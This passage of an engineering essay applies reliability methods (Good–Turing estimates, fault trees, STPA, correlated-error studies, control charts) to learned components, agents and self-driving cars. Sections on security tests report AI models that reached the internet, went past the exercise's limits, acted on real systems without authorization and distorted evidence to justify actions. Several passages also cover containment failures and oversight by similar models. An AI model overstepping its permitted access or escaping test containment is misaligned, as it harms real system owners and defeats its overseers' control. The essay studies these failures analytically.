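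The estimate can vary a lot in small samples (*An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, 2026). Even with 200 failures, if another 15 kinds occurred exactly twice, an approximate 95% interval would run from 12% to 28%. The 20% also applies to failures, not tasks, so if an agent fails on one task in 1,000, a new kind of failure should appear about once in 5,000 tasks. The estimate does not measure how serious the new kind will be.

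The method assumes that the failures are IID and that the next one comes from the same distribution. If one snowstorm makes 30 cars fail in the same way, the record contains 30 repeats from a single event, and the estimate is too low. If developers fix every kind of failure the first time it appears, almost every failure in the record will be the only one of its kind. The estimate will be close to 100% even if failures have become very rare.

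It also depends on how finely the kinds are divided. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the idea to software that recognizes human activities from motion sensors. Subdividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 categories and left a larger share of the data in categories with few examples. With still finer categories, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples.

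Pal and colleagues calculated that 95% from the observed share of each category, which gives a category with no examples a probability of zero. It therefore measures how thinly the data cover the known categories, and it is not a Good–Turing estimate, although they present it as part of a Good–Turing framework. In the public data set they used, successive five-second recordings overlapped by half and came from two people, so they were far from independent.

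The security tests are an extreme case of the same difficulty. Anthropic counts seven runs and four incidents, while Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one issue. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 100% if each of the four incidents is a different kind, and zero if all four are the same kind. An analyst should therefore define the kinds before reading the records, and should not expect much from the method until there are dozens of failures.

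### Many rare surprises

How quickly testing reveals new kinds of failure depends on how many kinds there are and how common each one is. Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this with two imaginary self-driving cars, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. Developers test each car for a billion miles and then fix every problem they saw.

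| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Nearly all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Good–Turing estimate after testing | Close to 0% | About 99% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long | 1.01 million miles |

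The Good–Turing row is an addition to Koopman's example. Both cars have about 1,000 surprises in testing, so their failure rates look the same. But almost all of the second car's surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the developers could tell that fixing them one by one will achieve very little.

Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail and suggests, with a question mark, that the real world looks like this. The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Retraining a detector on one half-covered sign might help with many others, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalizing from observed data will help. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that rare surprises have not prevented good results on roads the company has mapped. Failure records can help show whether the same will be true elsewhere.

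More recently, Koopman called remote assistance "the unlikely hero" in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Remote assistance would help only if the car detected in time that it needed help, which the software in Tempe did not do.

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for functions that are inadequate for their situation, accounts for unknown failures from the start. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes how the standard sorts scenarios into four classes, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for weaknesses in the system and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour. In the Tempe crash, which happened before the full standard was published in 2022, the weakness was the loss of the object's history, and the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the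 road. Each discovery makes an unknown scenario known, so engineers can deal with it.

Under the standard, developers have to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). They don't have to list every scenario. After release, they have to monitor the vehicles, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. This approach is more realistic than assuming that a fault tree is complete, but it requires the very long test distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

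A heavy tail makes the task even harder. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any developer can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticize the terminology of industry safety standards more generally for emphasizing specifically identified hazards and relying on assumptions about human supervision.

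### Failure-mode tables for AI

Starting from a list of failures that have occurred in similar systems can make a fault tree more complete. Manufacturers of pumps and valves have compiled such lists for decades. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed a version of failure mode and effects analysis for AI. They sort failures into four levels and use the security tests to show how a single incident can involve all four levels.

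| Level | What fails | Example from the security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, its data or the supporting software | The agent finds a path to the internet |
| Operational loop | The agent's checks and stopping rules | It continues past the intended limits |
| Agentic conduct | Compliance with permissions, honesty or privacy rules | It affects real systems without authorization |
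| Network and governance | Connections between agents, or human oversight | The testers' oversight is too weak |

Pan and colleagues' main table lists 12 failure modes, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. One is "evaluation-containment failure". Its causes include unintended internet access and overlap with real targets, and its controls include a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation. Pan and colleagues wrote this row after the incidents, which they cite. A testing company that had used it in early 2026 might well have prevented them.

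The Tempe crash is a better test because none of the rows was written in response to it. The closest row describes information lost when one agent summarizes its work for another. An imaginative analyst might apply it to a prediction program that discards an object's history, but the row doesn't mention anything like that.

The table is therefore useful mainly for preventing known failures from happening again. Lists of pump failure modes also came from experience, but pumps have changed slowly enough for those lists to become fairly complete. To see whether the AI list is becoming complete too, analysts could sort new incidents into the 12 modes, add modes for incidents that don't fit, and track the Good–Turing estimate over time.

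Incident reports rarely record exposure, so Pan and colleagues use them to identify causes, not to calculate rates. An analyst should not treat the four levels as independent events in a fault tree, because one incident can involve all of them.

### Starting from the controls

Leveson's alternative to fault trees is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls each process, with the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a controller might act in one of these dangerous ways, such as an inaccurate model of the process it controls.

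In the Tempe car, one dangerous case is that the software does not command braking while a person is crossing. This could happen if it represented the person as a stationary object, so an analyst would ask how a moving person could appear stationary. Another dangerous case is that the software leaves an emergency to the operator without alerting them. In the security tests, the testers controlled the model's access to the internet, and an analyst would have asked what feedback they had on whether the connection was closed. Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July, so they had no feedback that worked.

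These questions lead quickly to the right places, but the right questions are easy to ask once the answers are known. A fair comparison would give the same design to separate teams, have each use a different method, and check their lists of predicted failures against those that occurred later. ISO 21448 includes STPA among its methods for finding triggering conditions, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) examines STPA's suitability for this task by applying it to an autonomous vehicle. A trial of one method can show whether it is practical, but not whether it finds more than the older methods.

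STPA also produces no probabilities, so an analyst who adds its findings to a fault tree must get them from another source. In addition, "the software has a false picture of the road" is a single line in the analysis, although a learned component can form a false picture in more ways than anyone can list. STPA can show where such an error would be dangerous and where a backup is needed, but the analyst still has to find out which scenes cause it.

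### Looking inside the model

If researchers could explain why a network fails, engineers might be able to extrapolate its failure rate as they do for fatigue. Interpretability research looks for such explanations in a network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. Researchers have worked out the entire calculation in some small networks trained on one simple task. In large language models, they can find evidence that the activations represent a concept absent from the model's text.

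Anthropic used two tools of this kind to investigate the security tests. One describes an activation in words, and the other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. For Mythos 5, the results weakly suggested that the model's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But the first tool's descriptions can include invented details, and the second tool only scores single words. Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, although neither is a reliable account of how the model reached its decisions.

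Experiments on the model's behaviour produced clearer results. Researchers returned to points just before harmful actions, inserted a reminder about which systems were within the exercise, and ran the model again. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 55% when it came one step earlier, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This looks a little like a fatigue test, because changing one condition changes the failure rate in a regular way. But no theory predicts the figure for 30 steps or for a different model, so an engineer could not justify extrapolating from these results.

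Anthropic also looked for causes in the model's training by comparing Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training on tasks where the right response was to accept failure and stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more distortion of evidence to justify an action, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. This comparison identifies a contributing factor and a possible remedy, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause or an explanation for why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than its other models.

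As of late 2026, interpretability can therefore help explain a failure that has already happened, and it may suggest an event to add to a fault tree. It cannot produce a complete list of the ways a large model might fail, or justify applying a measured failure rate to new conditions.

Even the explanation of a past failure can change. In July, Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September, after further analysis, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly. An engineer who sorts failures by cause before fitting Weibull curves would have classified them differently in July and in September.

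## Are the errors of learned components independent?

Multiplying failure probabilities at an AND gate requires the failures to be independent. Designers of systems with learned components rely on this independence when they run a detector on the same object many times, so that a few misses do no harm, and when they use several models to check each other. Neither method works as well as calculated if the errors tend to coincide.

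### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's aircraft braking system is an example of repeated looks. While an aircraft taxis, a camera films the path ahead, and a neural network searches each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the pilots in case they have overlooked it. The network gets 12 images of each sign. Under a simple rule, the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, in any order, so 7 misses suppress the alert.

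The fault tree allows a probability of 0.0004 per flight for signs missed in this way. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, and therefore halves the figure to 0.0002. The next step is to work out how good the network has to be. If it misses each image with probability m, independently of the other images, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

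P(sign missed) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × m^i × (1 - m)^(12 - i),

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals 0.0002 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, and the formula then gives about 0.00005, a quarter of the budget. A network that misses one image in ten would be good enough, because seven misses out of twelve would be very rare.

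Developers can only estimate m from test images, so they also need to know how many to collect. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of n independent results is more than ε away from the true value:

P(error larger than ε) ≤ 2 exp(-2nε²).

Pai chooses 0.001 for this chance and 0.012 for ε, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Solving for n gives ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 images. If the network misses no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 0.112.

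### When misses come in runs

The 12 images are far from independent. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and has to detect the sign from 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react and the aircraft needs about 20 metres to stop, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for all 12 images, so they show almost the same scene.

To extend Pai's example, suppose the average miss rate is still 0.1 but varies from one approach to the next with the light, the weather and the dirt on the sign. A common model for this is the beta-binomial, which draws a new miss rate for each approach from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). With parameters 0.9 and 8.1, the average is 0.9/9 = 0.1, and the correlation between misses on any two images of the same sign is 1/(0.9 + 8.1 + 1), also 0.1. With this mild correlation, one miss raises the chance of missing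 another given image from 10% to 19%. But the probability of missing the sign rises to about 0.008, which is roughly 160 times the figure for independent images and 40 times the budget.

Other distributions with the same average and correlation as the beta distribution give different results, though the ones below all exceed the budget.

| How the misses occur (average miss rate 0.1) | Correlation | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the budget |
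|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| Miss rate of 0.005 on half the approaches, 0.195 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.0017 | 8 |
| Miss rate drawn from the beta distribution | 0.1 | 0.008 | 40 |
| Every image missed on 1.1% of approaches, independent misses on the rest | 0.1 | 0.011 | 55 |
| Every image missed on 10% of approaches, none on the rest | 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

Under the beta-binomial model with the same correlation, the network would need a miss rate of about 0.009 instead of 0.124 to stay within the budget.

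Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated series, so the network's answers are not independent. In defence, Pai argues that the requirements meet the budget by construction and that the binomial model only sets these requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated images.

The second part is right about one requirement, the limit of 0.0002 on missed signs. If developers test the system on complete approaches, runs of misses will show up as missed signs. To show that the system meets the limit, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, by the 3/n rule. But a network that misses 10% of the images passes the requirement on individual images whether the misses are scattered or concentrated in fog.

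The first part holds only if the misses are independent. Pai argues that random misses lie between the best and the worst possible behaviour, and concludes that a network with systematic errors will also stay within the budget if it meets the requirements. The last row of the table is a counterexample for the per-image requirements, because its network has a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and still misses one sign in ten.

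Correlation between test images also makes the estimate of the miss rate less precise. If the 26,393 images come in runs of 12, with a correlation of 0.1 within each run, they give about as precise an estimate as 12,600 independent images. It would be safer to write the main requirement for whole signs and treat the per-image rate as a guide for the developers.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

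The idea of using several different components is older than machine learning. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system chooses an output by vote. Its advocates hoped that teams who didn't communicate would make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and none of the others failed on more than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if the programs failed independently.

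Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier why this can happen without any contact between the teams. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. The average of θ over the operational profile is the ordinary failure probability p. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on a random input they both fail with probability

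average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

The probability that two programs both fail equals p², where p is the failure probability of each, only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, each program independently has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and neither fails on the rest. Then p is 0.01, and independence across all inputs would give a joint failure probability of 0.0001. The true value is 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.005, which is 50 times higher.

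The same formula applies to two networks trained by separate companies if some scenes are hard for both. A record of how the teams worked is therefore weak evidence that the networks' errors are independent.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of language models on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

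These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. The random baseline is also too low, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and two people who had never met might both choose it. The percentages still matter for voting, because two models that give the same wrong answer outvote a third model that is right. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement can alert a human reviewer.

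Choosing models from different companies made their errors only slightly less similar. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

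Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. This matters because two good models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. The measure counts only agreement beyond chance, treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

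Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and neither result gives a figure an analyst could use in a fault tree today. Both results are still evidence against assuming that better models will have more independent errors.

High correlations between forecasting errors deserve less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if 50% was the best possible answer each time. Some of the measured correlation therefore comes from outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

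### Agents built on one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports joint failure rates for pairs of agents over 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist, and ordinary code checked each agent's result. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small. The second ran on Mistral Small, a smaller model from the same company, or a Google model, for 6,000 missions each.

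| Model of the second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When both agents used the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 (90%) of those. Using different models weakened the association between their failures. The odds ratio, which is the second agent's odds of failing when the first failed divided by its odds when the first succeeded, fell from about 780 to between 100 and 130. Choosing the two models from different companies did not consistently lower it further.

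For a fault tree, the last column matters more than the odds ratio. Replacing the second agent's model with one from another company reduced the joint failure rate only from 36.3% to 33.1%, which is still more than twice the product of the two agents' separate failure rates. Pan and colleagues conclude from these experiments that engineers cannot simply multiply the reliabilities of agents that share a model.

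When failures tend to coincide, assuming independence overstates the risk at an OR gate and understates it at an AND gate. An OR gate applies if the system needs both agents to succeed, because either failure causes the top event. With the same model, independence predicts that at least one agent fails on 62% of missions, but the measured figure is 40%.

These fairly small models failed on more than a third of their missions. Some tasks were probably too hard for all of them, which alone would make their failures coincide. The percentages should not be applied to agents that fail once in a thousand tasks.

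### Training data as a common cause

Components can share a cause of failure without any contact between them. Suppose two companies each collect their own photographs to train a sign detector. Most people take photographs in daylight and good weather, so both collections contain few signs half covered in snow. Both detectors will tend to fail in a snowstorm, even if the companies used different cameras and network designs.

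Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, because their developers all take training data from the public internet. If many websites repeat a false claim, several models may learn it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training data as one likely reason for shared errors, along with similar fine-tuning on human preferences and similar architectures. None of the studies above varied only the training data, so the share of joint failures due to the data is unknown.

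A fault tree could represent this shared cause with the beta-factor model. In the amplifier example, the shared fraction of failures was 10%. In the experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues, pairs of agents that ran on the same model but exchanged no information both failed on about 84% of the missions where either did. When one agent failed, the other therefore failed more than 90% of the time.

It would also be hard to use a fraction estimated for another system. A power surge that destroys two amplifiers is a single event, whereas a gap in the training data remains until somebody retrains the model, and it causes failures only when inputs fall in that gap. The two sign detectors might almost never fail together in July but often in January, so their shared fraction depends on the operational profile as well as on the detectors.

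### One error that triggers another

Components in a sequence can also fail together because one passes its error to the next. In a driverless car, one module may detect objects in camera images and another in the three-dimensional measurements of a lidar, a sensor that scans with laser light. A third module combines the results to locate each object. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish primary errors, which a module makes on good input, from propagated errors, which bad input triggers. Records do not show which kind an error is. Bad input also makes a later error more likely but not certain.

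To estimate how much each kind contributes, they model the rate of errors in the later module as

λ(t) = λ₀ + sum over earlier upstream errors of αβ exp(-β(t - tⱼ)),

where λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, tⱼ is the time of an upstream error, and β is how quickly its effect fades (unrelated to the beta-factor). Each upstream error triggers α further errors on average. In one simulation, two upstream modules each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, λ₀ is 0.5, and α is 0.3 for both. The later module then averages 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 errors, about a fifth of them propagated.

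From 100 simulated data sets of this kind, the method recovered an average α of about 0.295. So it can separate the two kinds of error without labels, at least if errors spread as the formula assumes. The values of α in this test were inputs to the simulation, not measurements from cars. An earlier study, *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024), also used simulated data, with injected errors. Injecting errors lets the experimenter know where the trouble started, but the injected errors may not resemble those that occur on the road.

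Agents can pass on errors too. Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated their handoff experiment with a stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second. Their reported rates imply that Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions and that Mistral also failed on all 33. If the failures were independent, Mistral would have failed on about two of those. Mistral failed on 6% of missions overall, compared with 37% when the first agent was another copy of Mistral. The missions were not identical, but much of that improvement probably came from better input.

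Duplicating the second agent would not help with a propagated error, because every copy would receive the same bad input. As with the pumps that share a load, the analyst needs the probability that the second component fails given that the first has failed. If the first component fails 1% of the time, and the second fails with probability 0.01 on good input and 0.5 on bad input, then both fail with probability 0.005. Multiplying their average failure rates would give only about 0.00015.

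### Making the channels different

For two channels with different difficulty functions, θ₁ and θ₂, the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

If the inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two channels fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. Designers therefore look for channels that work in different ways, such as a camera and a lidar. For the same reason, pairing a language model with a conventional program that checks its arithmetic is a much better choice than pairing it with a language model from another company.

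Even different sensors have trouble in some of the same conditions. Pan, Zhang and colleagues injected missed detections into their driving simulation at rates that approximate published results for bad weather.

| Weather | Camera module misses | Lidar module misses | Both miss, if independent in that weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snow | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% | 27.5% |
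| Fog | 60% | 60% | 36% |

If each kind of weather occurred a quarter of the time, the camera module would miss 39% of objects and the lidar module 34%. Multiplying these rates gives 13%, but averaging the last column gives the correct figure, 18%. The product is more than a quarter too low, even though the modules fail independently in any given weather. An analyst can correct this by calculating the rate for each kind of weather separately, but only for conditions that somebody has thought of and recorded.

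Voting also requires voters of similar quality. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the chemicals with several statements, the best model never failed in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69, and the weakest failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70. Voting protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one alone.

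In this case the middle and weakest models never failed on the same run, although independence would predict about three such runs. But the middle model's failures all came from one of the seven chemicals, and the weakest model's came from three. If those chemicals were drawn at random, the chance of no overlap would be 4 in 7, so the 70 runs provided about as much evidence on correlation as seven would have.

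The vote adds its own failure mode. The only failure happened after a server error removed one model's answer. The remaining two models then had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting software itself failed on 5% of inputs, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. They recommend comparing any redundant design with the best single model and testing the voting rule like any other component.

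### Measuring or bounding joint failures

The most direct remedy is to run both channels on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. This requires no assumption about dependence, but it takes far more testing. If the channels failed independently, a tester could use about 3,000 failure-free inputs to show that each channel fails at most once in 1,000 inputs, then multiply the two bounds to claim at most one joint failure in a million. Supporting the same claim directly takes about three million inputs without a joint failure.

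Even if nobody has measured how often two channels fail together, their individual failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂, limit the probability of joint failure. It is at least p₁ + p₂ - 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. If both channels have the same failure probability p, the probability of joint failure can therefore be as high as p. This happens when they fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second channel adds no protection.

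This bound extends to whole fault trees. A cut set's probability cannot exceed that of its least likely event, and the top event's probability cannot exceed the sum over the minimal cut sets. In the reactor example, the valve and the electrical supply contribute 0.0002 and 0.0005 as before, but the pair of pumps contributes 0.01 instead of 0.0001, so the total rises from 0.0008 to 0.0107. For Pai's sign detector, a miss rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses in 12 images. The detector misses a sign overall only if it misses it in at least 7 images, so the probability of a missed sign cannot exceed 1.2/7, or about 0.17. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.0002 this way would require a miss rate of about 0.0001 per image.

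Such bounds are safe but often too weak to be useful. Measuring how smaller groups of components behave together can tighten them. With three channels, for example, the probability that all fail cannot exceed the joint failure rate of any pair, which is easier to measure. Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a general version for agents. They measure how often each pair or triple succeeds together, then use a computer to find the least favourable joint distribution that fits these measurements within their statistical error. For four agents and 717 missions, measurements of individual agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 0.25 on the probability that all four succeed. Adding the triples raised the bound to 0.41, and the observed rate was 0.53.

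Fitting a standard model of correlation instead, as the beta-binomial calculation above did, gives a single number, but that number can be wrong even if the model matches every individual and pairwise rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed this in a simulation with three components, where the true distribution matched a common model in those rates but had a lower chance that all three would succeed. The fitted model's lower limit on that chance should have been correct in 95% of trials. It was correct in 36% with 250 observations and in 1% with 2,000, because more data only narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The limit from their own method was correct in every trial.

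That method drops the assumption that agents are independent but still assumes that missions are IID. Its guarantees apply only to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents that produced the measurements.

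## Does the failure rate stay stable when the world and the model change?

A failure rate measured this year is useful next year only if the causes of failure stay much the same. They often do for a bearing, because steel and grease behave as before. A learned component is used in new surroundings, its developers update it, and some of the people who supply its inputs may want it to fail.

### A constant system of causes

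Walter Shewhart, who worked on telephone equipment quality at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked in the 1920s when past variation is a guide to future variation. His simplest example was writing the letter *a* repeatedly. Each letter comes out different because the paper, the pencil and the hand all vary a little, but the differences stay small enough for the handwriting to be recognizable. Shewhart called a process controlled if past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. This requires a constant system of chance causes, in which the probability of each result does not depend on the date. Such variation is also called stable.

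A cause that comes and goes, such as a worn tool, lies outside the constant system. Shewhart called such causes assignable because somebody can find and remove them. To detect them, he plotted results in time order on a control chart, with limits on either side of the average. In one of his examples, two types of telephone apparatus were each about 1% defective over a year, with a worst month of about 3%. Inspectors checked about 480 units a month of type A but only 150 of type B, so limits three standard deviations from the average are wider for type B. A rate of 3% is a sign of trouble for type A because it exceeds the upper limit of about 2.5%, but it is within type B's limit of about 3.3%.

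W. Edwards Deming wrote in the foreword to Shewhart's *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939) that until a process reaches this state, a statistician's calculations are by themselves "an illusion if not a delusion". This applies to any Weibull curve or basic event that an engineer uses to calculate a future risk. It is harsh, though, since a rough rate from an unsteady process can still show which of two problems is bigger.

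### The same detector in more rain

Suppose a sign detector errs on 0.1% of clear scenes and on 5% of scenes in rain at night. If night rain makes up 1% of its use, its overall error rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.

The operator then expands to a rainier city, where night rain makes up 20% of use:

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.08%.

The detector now fails about seven times as often, although nobody has changed it.

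An analyst who had kept separate error rates for the two kinds of scene could have predicted the 1.08% from weather records. This correction works if the error rate within each kind of scene stays the same. Waymo uses a similar correction when it compares its cars with human drivers, weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages.

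Only the inputs changed in this example. The failure rate can also change because the right answer to an input changes, because developers modify the model or its tools, or because someone picks inputs that make the model fail.

### New cities and new roads

Waymo's own figures show how much a crash rate can depend on location. They cover driving without a human driver through June 2026.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
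|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Austin's low rate is based on only about 11 crashes, so much of it may be due to chance. Phoenix and Los Angeles had more than 50 each, so the gap between their rates is less likely to be due to chance. Applying the Phoenix rate to Los Angeles would have predicted about a third fewer injury crashes than occurred. The human benchmark varies even more, by a factor of over three.

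These figures cover only surface streets, because Waymo does not yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison. Its cars have since had problems on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then issued two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. They cover all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important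 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, so these incidents are consistent with its crash rates. But nobody could have predicted them from a rate measured on city streets. The crash rates also include little driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much of it.

### When the right answer changes

Sometimes the correct response changes while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a shop's language-model agent tells customers that they have 30 days to return a purchase. If the shop shortens the period to 14 days and nobody updates the agent, it will give a wrong answer every time a customer asks about the return period. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. They list a decline in performance while the inputs look the same as the warning sign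 for this kind of change.

A failure count can shift in the same way when the definition of failure changes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes of self-driving cars. At first, any physical contact counted as a crash. On June 16, 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers.

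In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. An analyst who plotted reported crashes across June 2025 without adjusting for the new threshold could therefore see a steep drop even if the cars had not become safer.

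### Updates and school buses

Developers usually update a model to make it safer, but the update can leave the problem unfixed or create a new one. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Texas officials counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade publication. Five happened after Waymo had told the Austin school district in writing that software updates were in place. Waymo finished installing a further correction on November 17 and announced a recall in December.

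In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman had already called the matter a "three-time failure" of the company's engineers.

Incidents continued after the correction, so it did not eliminate the failure mode. It may still have reduced the failure rate, even if most incidents came afterwards, because the later period was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the three months before the correction and 30 in the twelve months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from about 6.7 to 2.5. To determine whether the correction had an effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

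An agent's behaviour can also change when its developers don't change the model. If a booking tool switches from writing dates with the day first to the month first, an agent that worked yesterday may book the wrong date today.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker, unlike rain, can search for scenes that a detector misreads. The probability of failure on demand is an average over the operational profile, but an attacker can ignore that profile and keep using whatever input works.

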